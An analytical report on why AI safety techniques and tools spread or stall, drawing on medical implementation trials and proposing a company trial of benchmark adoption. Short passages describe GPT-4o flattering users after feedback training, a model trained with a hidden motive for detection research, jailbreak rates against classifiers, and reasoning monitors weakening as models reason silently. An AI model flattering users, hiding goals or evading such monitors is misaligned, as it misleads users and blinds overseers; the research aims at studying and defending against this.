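| What kind of change is it? | Narrower: testers must speak one of five languages |
| Does it preserve the essential parts? | Yes, testing still happens even if the fairness scores are good |
| Why did they make it? | The product works only in those five languages |

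Suppose the team later cancels the user testing the week before a launch because the fairness scores look good. That defeats the purpose of the item, which is to find harms that the scores miss. Without a record of the change, the next team to copy the checklist might never learn that the item existed.

Answering eight questions for every small edit would be tedious, and busy teams would probably stop doing it. But the systems that store software teams' files already log who changed what and when, so teams would mainly need to add the reason for each change and whether it affects an essential part.

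## Safety techniques that spread and techniques that did not

Unlike a benchmark, a safety technique built into a model or product works without anyone having to remember to run it. But companies have adopted some of these techniques much faster than others. One plausible explanation is that a technique spreads if it improves the product or lowers the company's risk of lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. The histories of four techniques provide a rough test of this explanation.

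### Training on human preferences

A language model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. Training on human preferences teaches it to answer. People pick the better answer in each pair, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), using video games and simulated robots. In January 2022 OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its paying developers, and that November it launched ChatGPT. Anthropic published its own version in April 2022, and Meta described using the method for Llama 2 in July 2023. The technique took more than four years to go from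 a research paper to a commercial language model, and less than two more to become normal among the leading companies.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the benefits of training on human feedback in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the full-sized GPT-3 this way took less than 2% of the computing used to build it, though OpenAI also had to pay people to compare answers. The trained models also invented facts less often and, when told to be respectful, produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs, but they did no better on tests of social bias.

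A company could have adopted the method just because it produced better answers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) says that applied alignment research, which includes this kind of training, helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

But people also like flattery, and a model can learn to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it praised users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. The method's popularity is therefore good evidence that it makes models more pleasant to use, but weaker evidence that it makes them safer.

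### Classifiers that screen conversations

A classifier here is a separate model that checks a user's request and the chatbot's answer, and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. Most users don't benefit from it directly. It also uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

OpenAI has offered developers a free moderation classifier since 2022, and Meta released another, Llama Guard, in 2023. The best published cost figures are for Anthropic's system, which is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic wrote rules in ordinary language about what to allow, such as college chemistry homework, and what to block, then used the rules to generate training examples.

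According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. The team then reduced both the refusals and the computing power, partly by building the classifiers from a smaller model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor from January 2026 that uses much less computing power.

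| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |
| Where Anthropic measured refusals | 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai | One month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Result of attacks | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |

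The fall in refusals is less certain than the fall in compute use. The *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (2025) reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points, which is only 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations. The later figure counts queries rather than conversations and comes from a trial in which the classifiers ran alongside the live service.

Most of the saving in computing comes from checking in two stages. First, a probe, which is a very simple classifier, checks the internal activity that the model already produces while writing its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a trial in which the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more powerful classifier.

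Anthropic switched on its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without waiting for the cheaper version, because its safety framework required stronger safeguards for models that might help people make such weapons. Two months later, OpenAI described a similar two-stage check for biology in its system card for ChatGPT agent. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many of the companies that build products on these developers' models add their own safeguards.

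A low average rate of wrongful refusals can still be a serious problem for some customers. Suppose one request in 200 comes from a biologist, and biologists get all the wrongful refusals. If the system wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, it wrongly refuses 10% of biologists' requests.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Narrowing the safeguard instead of removing it is a form of adaptation.

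Since June 2026 Anthropic has also used a less compute-intensive check that looks for misuse without blocking anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each answer, the model receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. This adds little computing because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

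That rate would be too high for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful by the stronger classifier's standard, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. But the stronger classifier, or human reviewers, would then have to check only about 11,000 conversations instead of a million.

### Marks on generated images

Developers can mark an image as AI-generated in ways that software or people can recognise. A note in the file's metadata (the information stored alongside the picture) takes little work to add, but it is easy to remove, and social networks often strip it automatically. An invisible watermark changes the pixels slightly, so it stays with the picture even if the metadata is removed. A visible label lets viewers see that the image is AI-generated without using any software to check.

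Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. They made at least two images with each, including one deepfake (a realistic fake, such as Donald Trump in a McDonald's). They then checked the image files and the providers' documentation for evidence that the images were marked as AI-generated.

| How the provider gets its model | Generators | With a machine-readable mark | With a visible label |
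|---|---|---|---|
| Develops its own | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Connects to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses other people's models under its own name | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Of the 19 generators that marked images, five marked only some of them. Twelve of the 19 used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks; Google's Gemini used both.

Six of the eight providers with invisible watermarks didn't mention them. The watermarks matched those of an open-source program that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use with some of their image models, so these providers probably got a watermark by keeping a default setting. But many other generators built on the same two companies' models had no detectable watermark. A default can spread a technique to people who have never thought about it, as long as nobody switches it off or accidentally removes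 it.

Commercial incentives differ between providers. Customers often want pictures that don't look artificial, which discourages marking. Companies that also run a search engine or social network have reasons to mark images, since they may be liable for harmful fakes on their own sites. Developers of large models also want to avoid training future models on generated pictures, which can make those models worse. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that many of the providers that marked images were companies like these, including Google, X and Microsoft.

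These companies also tend to have more engineers, so the high rate of machine-readable marks among them could reflect skill as much as incentives. Visible labels help separate the two explanations because adding them takes little skill, yet only two of the ten companies with their own models did so. Five of the nine generators with visible labels let users remove them, and three of those five let only paying customers do so, which made the label partly a way to sell subscriptions.

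The count may miss secret watermarks. Meta, for example, says it uses an invisible watermark but hasn't released the software that detects it. More generators may also mark their images now than when the count was made. The count came before the EU's labelling rules were due to apply, and *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) notes that China requires marking too.

ChatGPT's images carried metadata when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them, but in August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text and not released it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to sales for withholding the watermark, including that people could remove it by having another model reword the text, and that watermarking might stigmatise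 people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand models completely, by breaking them into components and working out how those interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that progress towards this goal has been slow. The team now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

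Some researchers think complete explanations are still a realistic goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, a company would have to turn that understanding into something it could use before a launch.

Methods that turn a model's internal activity into text have moved into use much faster. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that trains two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of some internal activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The description scores higher when the reconstruction is more accurate.

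Anthropic tested the method on a model that it had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated investigators using the method found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, even though they couldn't see the training data that had created it. With other tools, they found it in less than 3%. The method's descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as phrases that don't appear in the conversation.

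The method takes a lot of computation, because describing the activity at a single point in a conversation takes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic still used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the method impractical for reading an entire long conversation. By December, according to Lindsey, tools of this kind were forming the basis of monitors in Anthropic's live service, although they weren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

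Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their answers and written reasoning. Anthropic wants these tools because that easier method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Rogers's terms, the relative advantage of reading internal activity has grown.

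*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) came with training code and versions of the tool for popular open models. Other developers can therefore try the method, but there is no public count of how many have.

### Where company research is concentrated

Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

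The companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% versus 12%), after adjusting for how many of a paper's authors worked at each institution. But the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Papers on risks in use, such as misinformation or errors in medical settings, made up 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of all the universities'.

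The overall gap between companies and universities is small, but some topics differ more. The rates below come from the study's adjusted counts.

| Topic | Company papers | Per 1,000 company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Finance | 9 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Medicine | 9 | 6 | 53 | 15 |
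| Misinformation | 8 | 5 | 53 | 15 |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the rate of universities, but on misinformation at only a third of the universities' rate. This fits the explanation that companies favour work that improves their products, since customers notice wrong answers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The difference in medicine may simply be because several of the universities have medical schools. None of the papers on users' behaviour covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

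These counts are small and depend on keywords in titles and abstracts. The database also has gaps. For example, it lacked a proper record of the OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which had about 13,000 citations.

Only four papers in the database covered moderation and filtering, even though Strauss and colleagues describe content moderation as widely deployed. A shortage of papers on a technique is therefore poor evidence that companies don't use it, but it does make the technique harder for smaller companies to copy.

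### Do techniques spread because they help the product?

| Technique | Known use | Main cost | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Leading chatbot developers | People's time to compare answers | Users and the developer |
| Classifiers against weapons misuse | At least Anthropic and OpenAI | Computing and wrongful refusals | People whom misuse could harm |
| Machine-readable marks on images | 19 of 50 generators in 2025 | Customers who want unmarked pictures | Viewers, and companies that host images |
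| Turning internal activity into text | Anthropic | Computing, and staff time to check the descriptions | The developer's safety staff |

Training on human preferences fits the explanation best, and image marks fit it fairly well. Anthropic's classifiers are the hardest for it to account for, because the company accepted using nearly a quarter more computing power for a safeguard that made its product slightly less useful.

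Fear of liability could be part of the reason. A chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon would be a disaster for its developer as well as for the victims. But nearly every safety technique reduces some legal or reputational risk, so this argument can explain the adoption of almost any of them after the fact. To be useful, it would also have to predict which techniques companies turn down.

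Anthropic's public commitments may be a better explanation. The company would have openly broken its own framework if it had released Claude Opus 4 without stronger safeguards. It has since set dated goals for testing the classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. However, a company can choose commitments it already wants to keep, so the framework and the classifiers may both result from Anthropic's leaders' beliefs about catastrophic risk. Strauss and colleagues think that such beliefs, as well as commercial incentives, have shaped what the companies research.

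Practical burdens still mattered after adoption. Anthropic reduced the computing its classifiers used, and then the number of biology requests they blocked. Its probes came out of interpretability research, a field with few obvious commercial uses, and became attractive once they made a safeguard cheaper to run. Apollo also adopted Inspect partly to save work.

Two of the four techniques have detailed public histories mainly because Anthropic chose to publish them. Other companies may use equally expensive safeguards without describing them, and a technique that a company tried for a month and dropped usually leaves no public record. Successes are therefore easier to find than failures, and four cases are too few to correct for that. A fairer test would be to take every safety technique presented at a major conference in one year and ask several companies which they had tried, which they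 still used, and why they had dropped the others.

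## Which efforts to increase use have been tested

The histories of these techniques suggest why companies adopted them, but they can't show whether a reminder, a training visit or a feedback report would have led people to use a neglected tool. Testing that requires giving the help to some people, withholding it from similar people, and comparing the two groups. Medical researchers have run hundreds of these comparisons, but researchers who study AI developers have run very few. Of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two used controlled experiments.

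### How a trial of an implementation strategy works

Suppose a health authority wants to know whether feedback reports would get more diabetic patients their yearly eye examination. It randomly chooses 20 of its 40 clinics to receive the reports, while the other 20 carry on as usual. A year later, researchers check the patients' records. *A systematic review of electronic audit and feedback* defines the usual outcome in such trials as the percentage of patients who received the recommended care.

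| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with reports | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Clinics without reports | 50% | 53% | 3 points |

The reports raised the rate by 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points, or 50 more examinations for every 1,000 patients. Without the second group, the authority would have credited the reports with all eight points, including the three that would have come anyway. The same result could be reported as a 9% relative increase (58 ÷ 53 = 1.09), which sounds nearly twice as large.

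Researchers often assign whole clinics or doctors, rather than individual patients, to the groups being compared. Otherwise, a doctor who gets a reminder about one patient may remember the advice when treating the next, who is in the comparison group. A trial of mental health care in New York, *Comparing multi-level and system-level strategies for the sustainability-implementation phase*, grouped patients by doctor for this reason.

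Assigning whole clinics rather than individual patients makes a trial less precise, because patients at the same clinic tend to get similar care. Statisticians measure this similarity on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (every patient at a clinic gets the same care). If the similarity is 0.05 and each clinic has 50 patients, they divide the number of patients by 1 + (49 × 0.05) = 3.45. The 1,000 patients in each group then provide about as much information as 290 patients assigned individually.

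Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the volunteers may still be atypical. *Implementing work-related Mental-health guidelines in general PRacticE (IMPRovE)*, an Australian trial, recruited 127 GPs from 96 clinics, with a response rate of 1.9%. GPs who volunteer for a study of a guideline are probably more interested in it than those who don't.

### What the medical trials found

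Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, has published reviews of five common strategies. The table gives the median gain in percentage points and the range that contains the middle half of the results.

| Strategy | Studies | Search ended | Median gain | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | 84 (32 randomised) | 2019 | 4 | 1 to 9 |
| Educational visits | 69 | 2007 | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
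| On-screen reminders | 28 | 2008 | 4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 |
| Audit and feedback | 292 | 2020 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 |
| Strategies tailored to known barriers | 79 | 2024 | "Slight" | Not comparable |

The medians do not reliably rank the strategies, because the Cochrane reviews cover different decades and kinds of care, and many trials mixed strategies. In the feedback trials, for example, 56% of the groups also received some education. Printed materials have a better median than feedback, but *Implementation of healthcare guidelines in public health*, a 2026 review of reviews, reports that passive methods such as handing out materials were consistently the least effective kind of education.

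### Leaflets, visits and reminders

Sending doctors a leaflet, a journal article or a printed guideline takes little effort per doctor. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* concludes that these materials probably improve practice a little but make little or no difference to patients' health. Computerised versions were probably no better than paper.

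The AI equivalent is a research paper, a blog post or a page of instructions, which is how most safety tools reach the public. Hugging Face does somewhat more for model cards by publishing guidance and training materials and displaying each model's description under the heading "Model Card", though it doesn't check what the description contains. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) compared a sample of public model cards with the original proposal in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* and found that the cards fell far short of it. The cards contained especially little information on how developers had collected the data, what the test statistics meant, and any concrete measurement of ethical problems. Hugging Face offered the same guidance to everyone, so we can't tell how much worse the cards would have been without it.

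In an educational visit, a trained person goes to the doctor's workplace to explain a recommendation and often to discuss what makes it hard to follow. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* found fairly consistent gains for prescribing, with the middle half of results between 3.0 and 6.5 percentage points. For other kinds of care, the middle half of results was between 3.6 and 16.0 points, and the reviewers couldn't explain the variation. Eight trials compared visits with another strategy, usually feedback, and the visits worked slightly better.

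An engineer who helps a product team run a benchmark for the first time does much the same job. Apollo got this kind of help from Inspect's developers, who answered its questions within hours. One of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also describes practitioners learning from mentors and colleagues at work. Both accounts are encouraging, but neither compares teams that had help with similar teams that didn't.

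A doctor ordering antibiotics for a child's ear infection might see an on-screen reminder of the best dose. Cochrane's *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health* found a median gain of 4.2 points from such reminders, but a quarter of the results were above 18.8 points. The reviewers found no feature that was consistently associated with the larger gains.

### Prompts inside a coding notebook

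Facebook's delivery of bug reports during code review is probably the best-known reminder in software. For documentation, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an extension to JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code in notebooks, which divide the code into small blocks. DocML lets them write and update a model card in JupyterLab, prompts them to complete the recommended sections, particularly those on ethics, and helps them check the card's quality.

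The timing is sensible because a data scientist who has just removed incomplete records from a dataset knows which ones and why, but may not remember three months later when writing the card. Documentation also goes out of date as the model changes, so being able to revise a card beside the code could matter as much as the first prompt.

In a laboratory study with 16 participants, Bhat and colleagues found that data scientists using DocML adopted better ways of managing documentation. They also thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and the setting in which they were developing the model.

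This is one of the more direct tests of a strategy for getting people to use an AI safety tool properly, but a laboratory session removes the main obstacle developers describe, which is other work with a deadline. It also can't show whether people would start dismissing the prompts after a month, as many people do with repeated prompts from software. A company could find out by giving DocML to half of its data science teams and comparing the model cards the two groups publish over the next year.

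### What makes feedback work

Audit and feedback means measuring how often doctors follow a recommendation and giving them the results, usually beside a target or other doctors' figures. The median gain in the current edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, first published in 2025) comes from 177 of its 292 trials. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), more than twice the median.

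The median was larger in earlier editions, at 7 points in 2003, according to *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science*, and 4.3 points in 2012, according to *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*. The editions used different trials and methods, so feedback has not necessarily become less effective. The criticism in *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* is instead that three editions over ten years had reached the same conclusion without settling when feedback works best.

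In the 2025 edition, gains tended to be larger when the report covered the individual doctor instead of the whole team, compared the doctor with top performers or a fixed standard, and included a specific plan for improvement. It also seemed to help if the doctor already knew the person promoting the change, could discuss the results as well as read them, and had support in acting on them. Comparing doctors with their peers' average made no significant difference, perhaps because many would find they were already above it.

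Surprisingly, repeated feedback went with smaller gains. This may be because researchers repeat feedback when they expect a habit to be hard to change. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Trials that tested two versions of feedback against each other support two of the ideas: comparing doctors with their peers, and making the most important cases easy to find and act on.

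A company could apply this to safety tests quite easily. Consider two messages to a product team:

- "The company ran the safety benchmark on 62% of its releases last quarter."
- "Your team tested three of its last ten releases. The best teams tested nine. Six of the seven you missed were small updates, which bypass the release script. An engineer you worked with last year has fixed this for another team and can help you on Thursday."

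The second message should work better if developers respond as doctors do. But it takes more effort to write, because someone has to look at why the team missed those releases.

Public scorecards are the nearest thing the AI industry has to audit and feedback. Companies can use Stanford HAI's table of benchmarks or the Foundation Model Transparency Index to compare themselves with competitors. But these scores describe a whole company and come from outsiders who have no part in its daily work. We also can't tell whether the scoring has changed what companies disclose, because there is no unscored comparison group.

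Feedback inside companies can fail too. At one company covered in interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, engineers could all see a fairness metric but didn't necessarily act on it. As far as the interview shows, the metric didn't come with a plan for reducing the differences it measured.

### Matching the help to the obstacle

Tailoring means finding out what stops people in a particular place and choosing strategies to address it. For instance, if nurses find a guideline too long to use in a short appointment, a one-page summary might help more than another lecture.

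Cochrane's *Do strategies that address specific problems in healthcare improve professional practice*, updated in February 2026, found that tailored strategies probably bring slight improvements over untailored ones, with a similar result when compared with no strategy. This is a little odd, since untailored strategies should help somewhat, so the improvement over no strategy should be larger. The trials differ so much in what they did and measured that the two results may not be comparable.

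The 2015 edition, *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, combined 15 trials and reported an odds ratio of 1.56. Odds are the number of patients who get the care divided by the number who don't, and tailoring multiplied them by 1.56. That would raise the share of patients who get the care from 50% to 61%, but from 90% to only 93%. Comparing this result with the other reviews' percentage points therefore requires knowing the share of patients who already got the care.

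The weak results may come from matching remedies poorly to barriers. Fischer, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Barriers and Strategies in Guideline Implementation*, reviewed 69 articles and paired common barriers with plausible remedies, such as education for doctors who don't know a guideline, feedback for those who doubt it, and clearer roles for those short of time. They also noted a lack of evidence on how best to choose a remedy for each barrier, so a team may identify a barrier correctly and still have to guess how to address it.

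AI researchers have mostly tailored the tools themselves rather than the support people get in using them. Deng and colleagues found 19 studies that proposed something new for a particular product, industry or stage of development. One of these tools, Farsight, helps people spot possible harms while they are still trying out ideas for a product based on a language model. Its designers worked with ten industry practitioners. People who help design a tool are likely to say it fits their work, but that doesn't show whether their colleagues will use it, or for how long.

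### Students who had to use an ethics method

A company can also require developers to use a tool instead of persuading them. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five student teams that had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for working through an ethical problem. Each team of four or five designed a prototype of a futuristic product during a ten-week course at a Finnish university. The students had two lectures on the method, written instructions and regular sessions where they could ask questions, which is more help than most developers get with a new tool.

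None of the teams liked the method. They cared more about having a viable product, finishing on time and competing with the other teams. One team said the method "was a burden for us" and that they remembered it only after they had designed something. The same team found ordinary conversations about ethics much more useful, and then had to force the results into the required format.

The requirement still produced a written record of the teams' decisions and reasons, and it made discussing ethics a normal part of the work. One team considered how somebody might misuse its vehicle and decided to register owners biometrically so that nobody else could drive it. But none of the teams found a reason of their own to keep using RESOLVEDD after the project. Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that commitment created by outside pressure ends when the pressure does.

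The researchers interviewed the teams after the course but didn't follow them into later projects, so this conclusion rests on what the students said about their motives. The study also had no teams working without the method, and the researchers accept that any other ethics method might have had the same effect. But the students' objections sound a lot like those of professional developers, who also said that such methods didn't fit how they worked and gave them no answers.

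The practical risk is that a company will require a tool for one high-profile launch and never mention it again. A standing rule in the release process, or an enforced legal duty, would at least keep up the pressure to use it.

### Why the gains are modest

A gain of three to six points is small when roughly two in three clinicians don't regularly follow a typical recommendation. One reason the gain is small is that most strategies remove a single obstacle, so they don't help doctors who face a different one.

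Doctors who already follow the advice can't improve much, and the feedback trials found larger gains where performance was initially poor. Doctors in the comparison groups also improve during a trial, because they read the same journals and attend the same conferences. The trial therefore measures only what the strategy adds to those other influences.

The evidence conflicts on whether using several strategies at once works better than using one. The feedback trials that added more strategies had larger effects. *Implementation of healthcare guidelines in public health* cites one review in which single strategies did about twice as well as combinations, and others in which combinations did better. Fischer and colleagues also found researchers on both sides. Combinations may look weaker than they are if people tend to use them on the hardest problems. They may also be carried out badly, because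 a busy clinic may only manage one change properly at a time.

Small gains can still be worthwhile when the strategy is cheap and reaches many people. An increase of four percentage points across 10,000 software releases would mean 400 more releases tested, though the benefit would depend on what the test catches.

### How far findings about clinicians carry over

The barriers to using clinical guidelines and responsible AI tools are very similar. Ciro Correa and colleagues drew on reviews that covered 960 studies of clinical guidelines. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work too little priority and more than 100 describe the tools and policies as too abstract for practical use.

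| Barrier | Clinicians | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Too little time to study guidelines or to apply them in a consultation | Product schedules that leave time only for superficial tests |
| Authority | Nurses skipped a risk assessment because they thought it was the doctor's job | Nobody clearly responsible for documentation |
| Fit | Guidelines that seem too rigid for everyday work | Guidelines that don't correspond to any stage of development |

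The two bodies of research may resemble each other partly because both rely heavily on asking people why they didn't do something, and nearly everyone can truthfully answer that they were busy. But the resemblance is probably real, because Infer's reports and the broken benchmark code provide evidence of effort and fit that doesn't depend on interviews.

Even with similar barriers, the same strategies may not work equally well in medicine and AI development, which differ in ways that could change the results a lot.

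The biggest difference between medicine and AI is the number of decision-makers. Thousands of doctors decide separately whether to follow a guideline, whereas a few companies decide how to test the leading models that everyone else uses. A strategy that persuades one of those companies could affect hundreds of millions of people, which an average gain in percentage points would not convey. Having so few companies also makes trials nearly impossible at this level. Suppose 12 developers take part, and five of the six that get help adopt a benchmark, compared with one of the six that don't. The difference is 67 percentage points. Yet if the help did nothing and six of the 12 were going to adopt the benchmark anyway, random assignment alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

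AI companies also keep much of their work secret, while medical researchers can often get prescription or test records. Deng and colleagues call access to practitioners a serious constraint and name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that need more study. So even the list of barriers may be incomplete for the companies where it matters most.

AI tools also go out of date faster than most treatments. The feedback review first appeared in 2025 with evidence up to June 2020. An AI review with the same delay would cover only tools from before ChatGPT. The delay matters less for evidence on strategies to increase use, because an engineer's reaction to a badly timed message is unlikely to change as quickly as the tools do. A larger change may come from coding agents doing work that engineers do now. If an agent prepares a release, an instruction to the agent might replace a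 reminder to the engineer, and trials on doctors can't show how well that would work.

AI developers have no equivalent of a medical licensing body either. Doctors can lose their licence, and many must keep up their training, which gives guideline writers a regular way to reach them. An AI company can require its engineers to take a course, but no profession-wide body requires it to offer one.

The last difference is that there is less evidence that AI safety tools work. Getting more engineers to run an untested benchmark may help nobody, whereas a trial that gets more doctors to prescribe a proven drug has probably helped some patients.

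Implementation scientists also don't always use their own methods. Most respondents to the survey by Damschroder and colleagues had not used the field's main framework to design a strategy. Implementation scientists find such frameworks too complicated, so an AI company could reasonably question whether it should adopt them.

That is a good argument against starting with a 48-factor checklist, but a much weaker one against the trials, because their results don't depend on whether the researchers used a framework. AI researchers can borrow the trial methods and the ideas about feedback, but the effect on developers may not be the same three to six points.

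### A trial that a company could run

A trial is feasible if it compares product teams instead of companies. Many firms have dozens of teams building chatbots and assistants on existing models, and each team releases often. These teams are much more like clinics than the 12 leading developers are.

Suppose a company has 60 such teams and has chosen a benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in documents). The trial could work as follows.

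- **Unit:** the company assigns teams at random, 30 to each group. Teams that share an engineer or a release script go into the same group, since help given to one would reach the other.
- **Comparison:** every team gets the benchmark, its instructions and an announcement. Teams in the first group also get a two-hour visit from an engineer, who sets up the test on their product and comes back once to discuss the results.
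- **Outcome:** the main measure is the share of releases in the next six months that the team tested beforehand, with the full set of questions, the original scoring rule and the version it actually released.

*Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* describes a similar comparison in an English trial in neonatal intensive care. In that trial, 45 units got active help in using a report's findings, while researchers simply put the report and slides on a website for the other 49. AI safety tools are usually just published in the hope that people will find them, so this is the right baseline.

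The outcome comes from release logs, not engineers' memories. It also measures fidelity, because a run with half the questions or on last month's version doesn't count.

A trial with 60 teams could detect only a large effect. Suppose each group has 30 teams and each team makes ten releases, for 300 releases per group. Teams tend to test nearly everything or nearly nothing, so the correlation between one team's releases might be as high as 0.4. Each group's 300 releases would then provide as much information as about 65 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.4, or 4.6). If 30% of releases in the comparison group get a proper test, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 54% in the other group. Detecting a five-point rise, which is typical in medicine, would take roughly 1,260 teams.

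A large effect is plausible here because Facebook's repair rate rose so much when the company moved Infer's reports into code review. 1,260 teams is not an unreasonable number for the largest firms, since the financial company in the interviews by Wang and colleagues had thousands of teams working on AI models.

The company should also check whether the extra testing makes its products safer. At the end of the six months, a separate group of testers could try new injection attacks on every team's latest release, without knowing which teams had been visited. If the visited teams run the benchmark twice as often but their products fail just as many of the new attacks as the other teams' products, then the visits increased use of the benchmark without making the products safer. The company could then stop promoting the benchmark and save everyone the time.

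Management could enrol every eligible team so that the trial isn't made up of unusually keen volunteers. The comparison teams could get their visits after the first six months, so that nobody permanently misses out. The company could keep its products and test results private by publishing only the totals for each group. It would need to commit to publishing before it knew the outcome, because otherwise readers would probably hear only about trials that went well.

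The visits would take about 120 hours of an engineer's time for the first 30 teams, assuming each return visit is as long as the first. Collecting the main outcome should take little extra time, since the logs already exist. The company could check the first group's logs again a year after the last visit. If testing has fallen back to the comparison teams' level before their own visits, the engineers will have behaved much like the Finnish students, and the company would need to build the test into its release process.

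## Laws and outside requirements

A law that requires companies to use a safety tool makes skipping it more expensive. In the earlier example, a company skipped a $100,000 test because the flaw it might have found would cost the company only $50,000 on average. Suppose a new law requires the test, inspectors check one company in ten, and the fine for having no test report is $1 million. Skipping the test now costs $150,000 on average, so the company has a good reason to run it.

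But the company could also spend $10,000 on a token test that finds nothing, and file the report.

| Choice | Testing | Average loss from the flaw | Average fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $0 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Full test | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Token test | $10,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

If inspectors check only that a report exists, the token test is the cheapest choice and customers are no safer than before. The full test becomes the cheapest if inspectors read the reports closely enough to recognise and fine more than 40% of the token tests they see.

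### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. It applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the software every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

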